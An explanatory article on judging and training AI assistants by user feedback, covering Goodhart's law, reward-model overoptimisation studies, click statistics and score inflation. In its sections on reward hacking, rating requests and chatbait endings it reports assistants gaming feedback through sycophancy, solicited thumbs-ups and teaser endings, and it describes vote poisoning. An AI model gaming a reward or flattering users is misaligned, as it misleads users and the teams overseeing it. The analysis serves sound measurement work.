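# User feedback as a measure of AI assistants: how thumbs-up clicks and engagement figures are gamed, and what to use instead

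## What a feedback score stands for, and why it can mislead

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are chat programs built on large language models. The companies that run them judge new versions partly by user feedback. Many assistants show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and some offer a heart or a short survey. The company can also see who came back the next day and how long they stayed. These figures cost little to collect, arrive quickly and, unlike most benchmark results, come from the product's users. But none of them directly measures whether the assistant helped, which is what the company wants to know.

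A proxy metric is an easily collected number that a team uses in place of its target, the thing it cares about. For an AI assistant, the target is benefit to the user. Explicit feedback is a rating the user gives on purpose, by clicking a thumb or answering a survey. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a rating. A user who keeps the assistant's edit presumably liked it, and one who asks the same question three times presumably did not like the answers. Implicit feedback includes engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product, and retention, which is the share of users who are still active after a period the company chooses. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts Meta AI users as retained if they are active between days 8 and 14 after their first active day.

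### One click and its three uses

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula, pastes it in, sees a plausible number appear and clicks thumbs-up. The click goes into a log, and a dashboard may combine it with thousands of others into a daily figure that engineers watch for a sudden dip after a release.

The company can also use it to choose between versions before launch. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get different versions of the assistant and the company compares the results. If version B collects more approval than version A, that counts in favour of releasing B. (Careful teams add a guardrail metric, a measure that must not fall below a set level, whatever the main measure does.)

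Finally, the company can train on the click by fitting a reward model, a second model that predicts how a user would rate a reply. The assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. All three uses appear in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. Lambert's *Preference Data* notes that some applications use the preferences they gather from users only to compare models, not to train them.

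These uses put very different amounts of pressure on the score. Looking at a dashboard doesn't by itself change what the assistant writes. An A/B test has some influence, since it may well favour a candidate that happens to flatter. But developers have to build that candidate first, and they don't choose between candidates often; OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. Training searches automatically and continuously, reinforcing any feature of a reply that raises the predicted rating, whether or not the feature helps the user. The Meta experiment with heart reactions that Han and colleagues describe ran for some 10,000 steps in batches of 128, or more than a million examples. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, argue more generally that the damage from a flawed metric depends on how much power goes into optimising it.

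Reward hacking means raising a measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose. One form that thumbs ratings can encourage is sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. This can happen even when every user clicks honestly. The spreadsheet user was pleased because a plausible number appeared, but the formula may still be wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that most human preference datasets capture what people like in the short term, so a model that does well on them may fail to serve people's longer-term interests.

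### Two rates with the same thumbs

Even "the thumbs-up rate" is ambiguous. It can mean the reaction rate, which is positive reactions divided by all responses shown, or the positivity rate, which is thumbs-up clicks divided by all thumbs clicks, up and down. Suppose version A of an assistant shows 10,000 replies and collects 100 thumbs-up and 25 thumbs-down. Its reaction rate is 1% and its positivity rate is 80%. Version B gives the same replies and differs only in having larger buttons. On another 10,000 replies it collects 150 thumbs-up and 75 thumbs-down, so its reaction rate is 1.5% and its positivity rate is 67%. Depending on the measure, a team could report that approval rose by half or that it fell thirteen points.

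Feedback scores can mislead because a great many replies get no reaction. In Han and colleagues' data, only about 0.1% of replies received a heart. The reaction rate includes the replies without reactions in its denominator, so it changes with people's willingness to click at all. The positivity rate leaves them out, so it doesn't count the disappointed user who closes the window without clicking anything.

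### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Here "target" means the proxy people try to improve, not the benefit it stands for. The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives him priority. Campbell held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the process it monitors.

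As a slogan, Goodhart's law is too broad, because a measure can fail for different reasons that need different remedies. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four such reasons and add that they often occur together.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. If a team tries ten versions of an assistant's standing instructions and keeps the one with the best thumbs-up rate, some of that version's lead is due to chance. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected true lead over the average is the measured lead times Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, a measured lead of two points implies an expected true lead of one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's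 curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

This does limited harm, because the higher-scoring version is still better on average. But that depends on how the errors in the score are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If enormous errors occur often enough (technically, if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's), the proxy and the target become negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing the version with the highest score is a bad idea.

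Extremal Goodhart occurs when a correlation that holds in the range where it was checked fails outside that range. For example, longer answers were usually better in the replies used to train a reward model, so the model scores length highly. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the training data, and the extra length no longer helps and may annoy users.

The causal variant arises when the proxy and the target are correlated but the proxy does not cause the target. In the Meta data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, plausibly because people say goodbye at the end of a conversation that went well. Saying goodbye more often does not itself make an assistant's conversations go well.

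Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. A product manager whose bonus depends on the positivity rate could show the rating box only after tasks the assistant rarely fails. A group of users who know that the company trains on thumbs ratings could all approve replies that favour their cause. The second party might also be the assistant itself. Gao and colleagues thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but warned that their results might not hold once models could do so.

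### The over-optimisation curve

Those results come from the best-known attempt to measure Goodhart's law in language models. Ideally, people would judge an assistant's answers at every stage as it is optimised harder against a reward model, but that takes too many judgements to be practical. Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxy score alone and treated the gold score as the measure of true quality.

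The simpler of their two optimisation methods was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34).

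Single questions are erratic, but the average over many follows a smooth curve. To draw it one needs a measure of how far optimisation has gone, and the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. Take the replies that the optimised system gives, ask of each how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the system favours replies that used to be rare. For best-of-n it has a simple form, log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, true quality relative to the starting model is

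R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α is the rate at which quality improves at first, and β determines how soon it stops improving. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, it rises from 0.9 at d = 1 to 2.1 at d = 3, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, and falls back to 2.1 at d = 7. At d = 10 it is zero again, so the system is no better than it was at the start, and further optimisation makes it worse. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a team that watches only the proxy has no sign that quality has begun to fall.

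These numbers were chosen for convenience, not measured. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion sampled answers per question. The experiments went up to n = 60,000, or d ≈ 3.2, and with α = 1 the peak falls within that range only if β is about 0.16 or more. The results above n = 1,000 tested the formula on new data, since the researchers had chosen it after seeing results only up to that point.

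The two coefficients correspond roughly to two of the variants above. Regressional Goodhart alone would slow the rise in quality but could never reverse it, so Gao and colleagues interpret α as reflecting this effect and attribute the downturn, and therefore β, mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. For reinforcement learning, described earlier, the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same gain, so a given d does not represent the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

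The gold model is also a proxy for what people want. In the riddle above, the winner at n = 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, and the gold model scored it above the sponge answer (0.55 against 0.48). Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between their labels and what people really want.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, largely avoid that objection by using problems with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with an ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Since n = 512 corresponds to a d of only 2.3, the downturn can come early. When Yu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that looked atypical, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%, which fits the extremal explanation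 well. The penalty helped less on BigBench-Hard, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. The rise and fall does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Theorists have since asked whether the downturn has to happen. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, or turns exactly once, in either direction. They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which overstates it, because steady improvement is one of the possibilities. *Tail Competition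 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving as long as correct answers dominate the top of the score range. The verdict on best-of-n also depends on how quality is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that with a well-chosen n the method is optimal when measured by win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its reply to a reference reply. It still hacks the reward when n is too large, but they also give a variant that provably does not decline.

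The original paper left open how the peak depends on the amount of feedback, which a company with millions of clicks would want to know. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that increases by a factor of only about 1.4 between a thousand comparisons and a million. For the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fits nearly as well, so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact form. The paper's theory also implies that the permissible KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, and a team that optimises further risks passing the peak, after which the gold score falls. As in the original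 paper, a reward model supplied the labels, and Aouad and colleagues leave the test with human preferences to future work.

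## Choosing a feedback signal and finding out who clicks

In those experiments, a model judged every pair of answers. Users of a real assistant choose what to rate and when, and mostly don't rate at all. So before a company optimises anything, it has to decide which reactions to count and find out who they come from.

### What assistants collect

The most familiar signal is the pair of thumbs buttons that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot attach to their replies (Gemini labels them "Good response" and "Bad response"). Users can click one or ignore both. The company often gets much more than the click. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumb lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID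 before using it. In Copilot, clicking a thumb opens a pane that asks what went right or wrong. Until the user presses Submit, Microsoft receives only the thumb, so it can count the click but can't find out what caused it. Microsoft (2026) also turns the thumbs into a "satisfaction rate", which its corporate customers see on a dashboard. The rate covers the past 28 days, and managers can filter it by job function.

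Meta AI users can give a reply a heart by pressing and holding it. Meta chose to train on hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. The heart has no negative counterpart, so a reply without one may have been bad, ordinary or good.

Session surveys cover a whole stretch of work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that only the rating is recorded. Claude Code may then ask separately for permission to upload the transcript, and Anthropic says it trains on neither. Microsoft also shows survey requests occasionally in its 365 apps. Because the company chooses when to ask, it hears from some people who would never have looked for a feedback button, although they can still dismiss the question. However, a poor rating for an hour's work doesn't identify which reply caused it.

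A side-by-side comparison asks the user which of two replies to the same prompt they prefer. Google occasionally shows these comparisons in AI Studio, its site for trying out models. ChatGPT has done the same with a split screen, according to a post on OpenAI's user forum, *How does the Feedback really work?*. Because the same person judges both replies to the same question, neither reply can benefit from an easier question or a more generous judge. But both replies may be bad, and the vote won't show that.

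Written comments can explain what went wrong. Gemini users can pick or type a reason after they click, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. In Claude Code, the `/feedback` command sends a report with the full conversation. Comments take the most effort, so a team will probably get fewer of them than clicks.

Follow-up messages need no button at all. A user who writes "no, the other column" has given feedback in the course of getting the job done. Researchers commonly sort such messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something the reply left out. (Coding assistants can also log which edits users accept and keep.)

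### How few people respond

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's developers use. They sampled 372 people who had made more than ten requests each, which gave them about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 user messages. They counted thumbs ratings and had a language model classify the tone of every message that followed a reply.

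Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback by hand. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a website where people go to compare models, and WildChat from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a much larger automated search, WildFeedback, which covered about a million ChatGPT conversations. The measured rates differ enormously:

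| Signal | How often it appears |
|---|---|
| Heart on a Meta AI reply | about 0.1% of replies |
| Thumb in Google's coding assistant | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Positive or negative tone in a message to the same assistant | about 8% of turns |
| Feedback in messages to ChatGPT, automated search | just under 4% of conversations |
| Feedback in LMSYS messages, labelled by hand | 43 of 74 second messages |
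| Feedback in WildChat messages, labelled by hand | 30 of 34 second messages |

Click rates are low everywhere. Rates of feedback in messages run from 4% to 88%, and most of that spread probably comes from how people counted. Liu and colleagues could only label conversations in which the user wrote again, and their LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in them. They also defined feedback broadly, counting "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative even though the user may be happy with the plot so far. The automated search surely missed a lot. When Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on their hand-labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained none. A newer model would presumably do better, but a team that reports a feedback rate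 from messages should first check its detector against a few hundred messages that people have labelled.

Messages also lean heavily towards complaint, because people have to write back when something needs fixing but can simply leave when they're satisfied. In the Google logs, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. A positivity rate computed from those turns would be roughly 12%, but that wouldn't mean 88% of the developers were dissatisfied.

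### Whether the messages are any use

Liu and colleagues doubted that follow-up messages make good training material. They showed a stronger model the replies users had complained about, along with the complaints, had it rewrite the replies, and trained on the rewrites. This helped on MTBench, which has short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is good and the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in 2,000 answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or deleting a vital condition from a database command, and asked models to improve each answer with and without a comment on it. A large model repaired 95.6% of the answers with the comment and 86.3% without, while a small model repaired 77.9% with it and 42.7% without.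 Results also improved on 1,000 real complaints, from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

They then took only the cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other revision had not, and asked a strong language model which reply was better. For the large model's revisions of real conversations, the judge picked the repaired reply only 34% of the time. A team that relies on such a judge could easily discard its users' comments as worthless.

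The planted errors are better evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. With real complaints, "fixed" meant that the new reply made the change the user had asked for, which favours the version that had access to the complaint. Human checkers also agreed with the automatic verdicts only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The result still makes it hard to dismiss the comments as noise, but it doesn't contradict the mixed results that Liu and colleagues got from training, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the revisions.

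Even a clear comment may apply only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, that doesn't show the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified 47.9% of them as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications.

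### How many replies a comparison needs

Rare clicks make for slow experiments. Suppose a team runs an A/B test and wants to know whether a new version gets more hearts. Let p₁ be the reaction rate of the old version and p₂ the rate that the team hopes to detect. The number of replies needed in each arm, meaning for each version, is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

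The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided test at 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, z₂ is 0.84. With a heart on 0.1% of replies, a 5% relative rise takes the rate from 0.00100 to 0.00105. The sum of the two is 2.80, whose square is about 7.85, so

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.002048 / 0.00005² ≈ 6.4 million replies per arm.

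At that size, the new version would collect about 6,750 hearts, some 320 more than the old one. The result would depend on that small difference among nearly 13 million replies. An assistant that shows 100,000 replies a day would need more than four months to reach that total.

When the base rate p₁ is low, the required number of replies per arm is roughly 16/(p₁r²), where r is the relative rise. A signal ten times as common needs about a tenth of the replies, and detecting a rise of 25% instead of 5% takes only about 280,000 replies per arm. Teams therefore have reason to prefer frequent signals and to distrust small experiments that report small gains.

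The formula assumes that reactions to different replies are independent, but one person's reactions are correlated because some people give hearts freely and others never do. This matters because an A/B test assigns each person, not each reply, to a version. If each person sees m replies and the correlation between one person's reactions is ρ, the team should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 replies per person and a correlation of 0.05, the 6.4 million becomes about 12.5 million.

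The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from a filtered dashboard. A department of 200 people who each get four replies per working day would receive about 16,000 replies over 28 days. At the rate Nam and colleagues found, fewer than a hundred of those would get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A positivity rate near 50% would then have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a manager who sees "satisfaction" fall from 56% to 50% has probably learned nothing.

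### Who clicks

More clicks reduce random error, but not the bias caused by differences between people who click and people who don't. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied, and 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up while 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, because annoyed people are more eager to be heard. Out of 10,000 users, 140 click up and 120 click down. The positivity rate is 140/260, or 54%, and it would still be 54% with ten million users.

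Write s for the share of satisfied users, a for the rate at which they click and b for the rate at which dissatisfied users click. Then

positivity rate = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b).

Nobody can work out s from the positivity rate without knowing the ratio of b to a. If satisfied users were twice as likely to click as dissatisfied ones, the same 54% positivity rate would mean only 37% of users were satisfied.

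Teams often care about changes in positivity rather than its level. The bias mostly cancels out of those changes as long as a and b stay constant. In the example, if satisfaction rises from 70% to 75%, positivity rises from 54% to 60%. But if satisfaction stays at 70% and the new version apologises so nicely that only 3% of dissatisfied users click, positivity rises to 61%, which is a bigger gain than the real improvement produced.

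The available evidence suggests that click rates depend a good deal on the kind of conversation. Han and colleagues observed that hearts on Meta AI cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding, so a version that handled spreadsheets better might hardly affect the number of hearts.

Praise in messages means different things on different sites, so a team can't assume that a signal validated on one product will work on another. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of 1,000 prompts of each kind from both collections. On LMSYS, prompts that led to praise were lower in quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from people trying to get the model to break its rules, who praised it when it did. On WildChat, where people came with work of their own, prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality.

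Users also stay silent for many reasons. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of them experienced with assistants on complex tasks and 5 not. Experienced users often repeated the request or fixed the answer themselves, and several found it hard to say what was wrong. The inexperienced users typically gave up, and some hadn't known they could give feedback at all. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they suggest that feedback underrepresents beginners, who may need the most help. Some people can't rate answers at all, because Gemini accepts ratings only from signed-in users and an employer can switch off the thumbs in Copilot.

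A team can correct for some of this by weighting. Say coding questions make up 60% of replies but only 20% of thumbs, and the positivity rate is 50% for coding and 80% for everything else. The raw rate is 74%. Weighting each group by its share of replies gives 62%, which better reflects how people use the assistant. But weighting corrects only for differences the logs record, such as topic, language or length of conversation. It can't correct the 70% in the earlier example, where people within every group click more readily because they are dissatisfied.

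Having outsiders read the silent users' conversations and guess how they felt is not very reliable. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with assistants that guide people through recipes and household repairs. When annotators judged conversations as good or bad, they agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users' own ratings only 61% of the time. Annotators can therefore agree with each other and still misjudge the user. Surveying randomly chosen users works better if enough of them answer.

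Some of the people who click are also dishonest. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user's votes can plant false content, such as facts about an invented animal or fake financial news, in a model that trains on them. A company that trains on votes should therefore limit each account's influence, discard votes on replies that the user dictated in the prompt, and check facts before a popular answer becomes training data. Even a large number of honest votes may not outweigh a few hundred coordinated ones.

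### A verdict before the outcome

Even if every user clicked and rated honestly, most would do so before they could tell whether the answer was right. Someone asks an assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, gets a clear and friendly yes, and clicks thumbs-up. Nine months later, the tax authority rejects the deduction. She is unlikely to change her rating, and the company will already have trained on it.

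Nam and colleagues note that a correct answer may also frustrate a user who doesn't understand it. Some users, like the one with the spreadsheet formula, may never find out whether the answer was right. One person in the *Feedback by Design* interviews described doing a "gut check" of an answer's high-level structure, and another admitted to pasting answers in without thought when short of time.

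The problem is worst for advice about people's lives. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on such advice records only how it sounded. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users had acted on the assistant's guidance against their own values, such as later expressions of regret, and found them in 0.018% of conversations. They treat their estimates as lower bounds, because users may not regret following the advice until much later, or may never come back to say so.

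How much this matters depends on how quickly the task produces a result. A developer in the Google logs wrote, "Thanks, that fixed the build error." She had already run the code, so she was reporting an outcome, whereas a rating given a minute earlier would have been a guess. In the study of recipes and repairs, users who finished the task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17 out of 5. This suggests that ratings can reflect results when users know them, though people who liked the assistant may also have been more willing to finish. With taxes, medicine or a quarrel with a sister, users click and send their next message before they know the result.

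### A checklist for choosing a signal

1. **Could the user know the answer yet?** Write down what she would have to see before she could rate the reply correctly, and how long that takes. If it takes longer than the conversation lasts, treat the signal as a measure of first impressions and name it accordingly on the dashboard.
2. **What is the denominator?** Decide whether to divide by replies, conversations, users or clicks, and store positive, negative and missing reactions separately. A change in people's willingness to click will then show up in the counts.
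3. **How long will a comparison take?** Put your own base rate into the formula, choose the smallest difference that would change a decision, and allow for repeated reactions from the same people. If the answer is four months and you release every two weeks, choose a more frequent signal.
4. **Who leaves it?** Compare people who respond with people who don't, by topic, language, experience and length of conversation. Repeat the comparison for each version in an A/B test.
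5. **What arrives with it?** A bare thumb can show that something is wrong but not what. Check that the conversation comes too, and that users have agreed to the use you intend.
6. **Who decides when to ask?** If the product prompts for a rating, fix the wording and timing before the test starts and keep them identical in every arm.
7. **What could one determined person do to it?** Find out how many votes a single account can cast. The answer matters far more if the votes will train a model than if they only feed a chart.

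## Raising the score through rating requests, answer style and conversation hooks

A team can raise a feedback score without improving the assistant's answers. Some methods change who clicks, some make the same content look more appealing, and some give people a reason to keep typing. A designer who adds a friendly request for feedback may only want more data, but the request still raises the score.

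### Asking the users who will say yes

In the earlier example, 70% of users are satisfied but the positivity rate is only 54% because dissatisfied users click more readily. Out of 10,000 users, 140 click thumbs-up and 120 click thumbs-down. Suppose the team then makes the assistant answer every "thank you" with a request for a thumbs-up. If a quarter of satisfied users thank the assistant and one in ten of those clicks, while the rest click at the old rate of 2%, the click rate among satisfied users rises to 4%. The assistant now collects 280 thumbs-up and still 120 thumbs-down, which raises the positivity rate to 280/400, or 70%, without any change to its answers.

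The request does not reliably correct the positivity rate. The rate matches the true share of satisfied users, 70%, only because both groups now happen to click at 4%. If the request worked better and satisfied users clicked at 6%, the positivity rate would be 78%, but still only 70% of users would be satisfied.

The team could also reach 70% by moving the thumbs-down button into a menu, if that halved clicking among dissatisfied users. Or it could improve the assistant until 82% of users were satisfied. The positivity rate is the same in all three cases, but the counts differ:

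| Change | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | All clicks | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 120 | 260 | 54% |
| Request after "thank you" | 280 | 120 | 400 | 70% |
| Thumbs-down moved into a menu | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |
| Better answers, 82% satisfied | 165 | 71 | 236 | 70% |

The rating request is easy to spot because it doubles thumbs-up clicks without changing thumbs-down clicks, which better answers should reduce. Hiding the thumbs-down button is harder to tell from a real improvement because it also reduces thumbs-down clicks. Better answers also bring in 25 more thumbs-up clicks, but with 10,000 users, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Complaints that don't depend on the button, such as messages telling the assistant it got something wrong, are more useful. If those continue at the old rate while thumbs-down clicks halve, the team has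 probably only made it harder to complain.

A team can also raise the score without adding a button, by changing the denominator. If each of the 10,000 users saw four replies, the original 140 thumbs-up equal 0.35% of replies or 1.4% of users. A team that treats silence as approval could report that 98.8% of users had no complaint. All these figures are correct, and they do little harm unless a chart switches from one to another between releases.

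Timing can have the same effect as a request. Suppose a coding agent shows its survey only after the user's tests pass. The average then leaves out every session that ended in failure. To catch this, the team needs to log every moment when the product could have asked for a rating, whether or not it did. Better still, the team can ask at random moments in a small, fixed share of sessions and use only those ratings for comparisons.

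Requests for a thumbs-up can also appear in replies without anyone on the team having written them. If replies with such requests collect more thumbs-ups, training on thumbs will favour those replies, much as training on hearts led a Meta model to produce "bye". Searching a sample of replies for words like "thumbs" and "rate" takes a few minutes and is worth doing before every launch.

### Ratings in other industries

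Online shops and marketplaces had these problems long before AI assistants did. In 2022 the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle a US Federal Trade Commission complaint alleging that it had automatically published four- and five-star reviews and held back lower ones.

Scores can also inflate without a seller suppressing anything. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, showed that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. The sellers may have improved, or the buyers may have become more lenient. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise in one marketplace to buyers applying lower standards.

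Their explanation is that leaving a bad rating has a downside for the rater, and that what counts as bad depends on what other people will infer from it. Once nearly everyone gives five stars, a four-star rating hurts the seller, so a mildly disappointed buyer also gives five, which pushes the average up further. When the marketplace introduced a new feedback system, raters were candid while their feedback stayed private, and scores began to inflate once it became public.

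Ratings of AI replies are private and nobody's livelihood visibly depends on them, so users should feel little pressure to rate generously. An assistant that tells users a thumbs-up would mean a lot to it brings back some of that pressure, because clicking thumbs-down then feels rude. Teams that want honest ratings should keep the request neutral and put it in the interface, outside the assistant's replies.

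A low price can also raise ratings. The theoretical paper *Harvesting Ratings* considers a market where customers rate value for money and later customers can't tell whether a good rating reflects quality or a discount. A low-quality newcomer can then sell cheaply at first to collect good ratings. An AI company could do something similar, even by accident, if it tested a new model on people who got it free or with generous usage limits. Their ratings would partly reflect the deal, so the comparison group should have the same plan and limits.

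### Answers that win votes

Anyone can see a long answer with headings and bold type before checking whether it's right. The best-documented case of style influencing votes comes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. LMArena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If model A is rated D points above model B, the expected share of votes for A is

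1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means A should win about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, putting it second. Meta earned this score with an "experimental" version optimised for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which readers found long, chatty answers full of emoji. LMArena also said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

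LMArena already had a partial remedy, which it calls style control and had introduced in August 2024. The usual statistical model explains each vote by the strengths of the two models, θ_A and θ_B. Style control adds terms for the differences in style between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = θ_A − θ_B + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄.

The four x values measure how far A's answer exceeds B's in length, headings, bold text and lists. Fitting the equation to all the votes estimates how much each feature sways voters, and the θ values then rank the models as if their answers had the same length and formatting. If the coefficient for length were 0.25, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of votes against an equally strong opponent. LMArena estimated that length mattered far more than the other three features.

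With style control, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth, so it may have been a strong model even without the padding. But the four terms don't include emoji, warmth or praise, so the model could have kept any votes it won that way. The downloadable version ranked 32nd, which makes explanations based on length alone unconvincing, but this isn't conclusive because the two versions differed in more than tone. Style control can also overcorrect. Some answers are longer because they include a step that shorter ones left out, and the adjustment takes away part of the credit they deserve.

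LMArena has since tightened its rules for model providers and made the style-controlled ranking its default. These changes don't address a second problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that providers could choose which results to make public. Selecting the highest score is an example of regressional Goodhart, described earlier. If 27 equally good variants each had a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would exceed that variant's true strength by about 20 points on average. The paper suggests that some of the site's problems arose gradually, as design choices and concessions to large providers accumulated. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis.

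A product team can test the effect of style more directly than with a regression. Suppose users prefer the new version's answers to the old version's 58% of the time. The team rewrites the old answers in the new style, with the same headings, length and tone but no new information, and shows users the old answers next to the rewritten ones. If the rewritten answers win 57% of the time, style accounts for nearly all of the new version's lead. The style may still be useful, since headings can help a reader find the right step, but the team should then measure whether readers find it faster. It shouldn't claim that the model has become more accurate.

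### Teasers at the end of an answer

An assistant can also raise engagement figures by ending a reply in a way that invites another message. In March 2026, ChatGPT users on Reddit complained about endings that resembled clickbait. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy 1970s hairstyle, that ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" without saying what the mistake was, so the user had to ask.

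OpenAI changed this within weeks. In its release notes, it promised fewer endings such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update*. Some people who complained said they had stopped using ChatGPT. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI intended the teasers or they emerged from training or testing on engagement.

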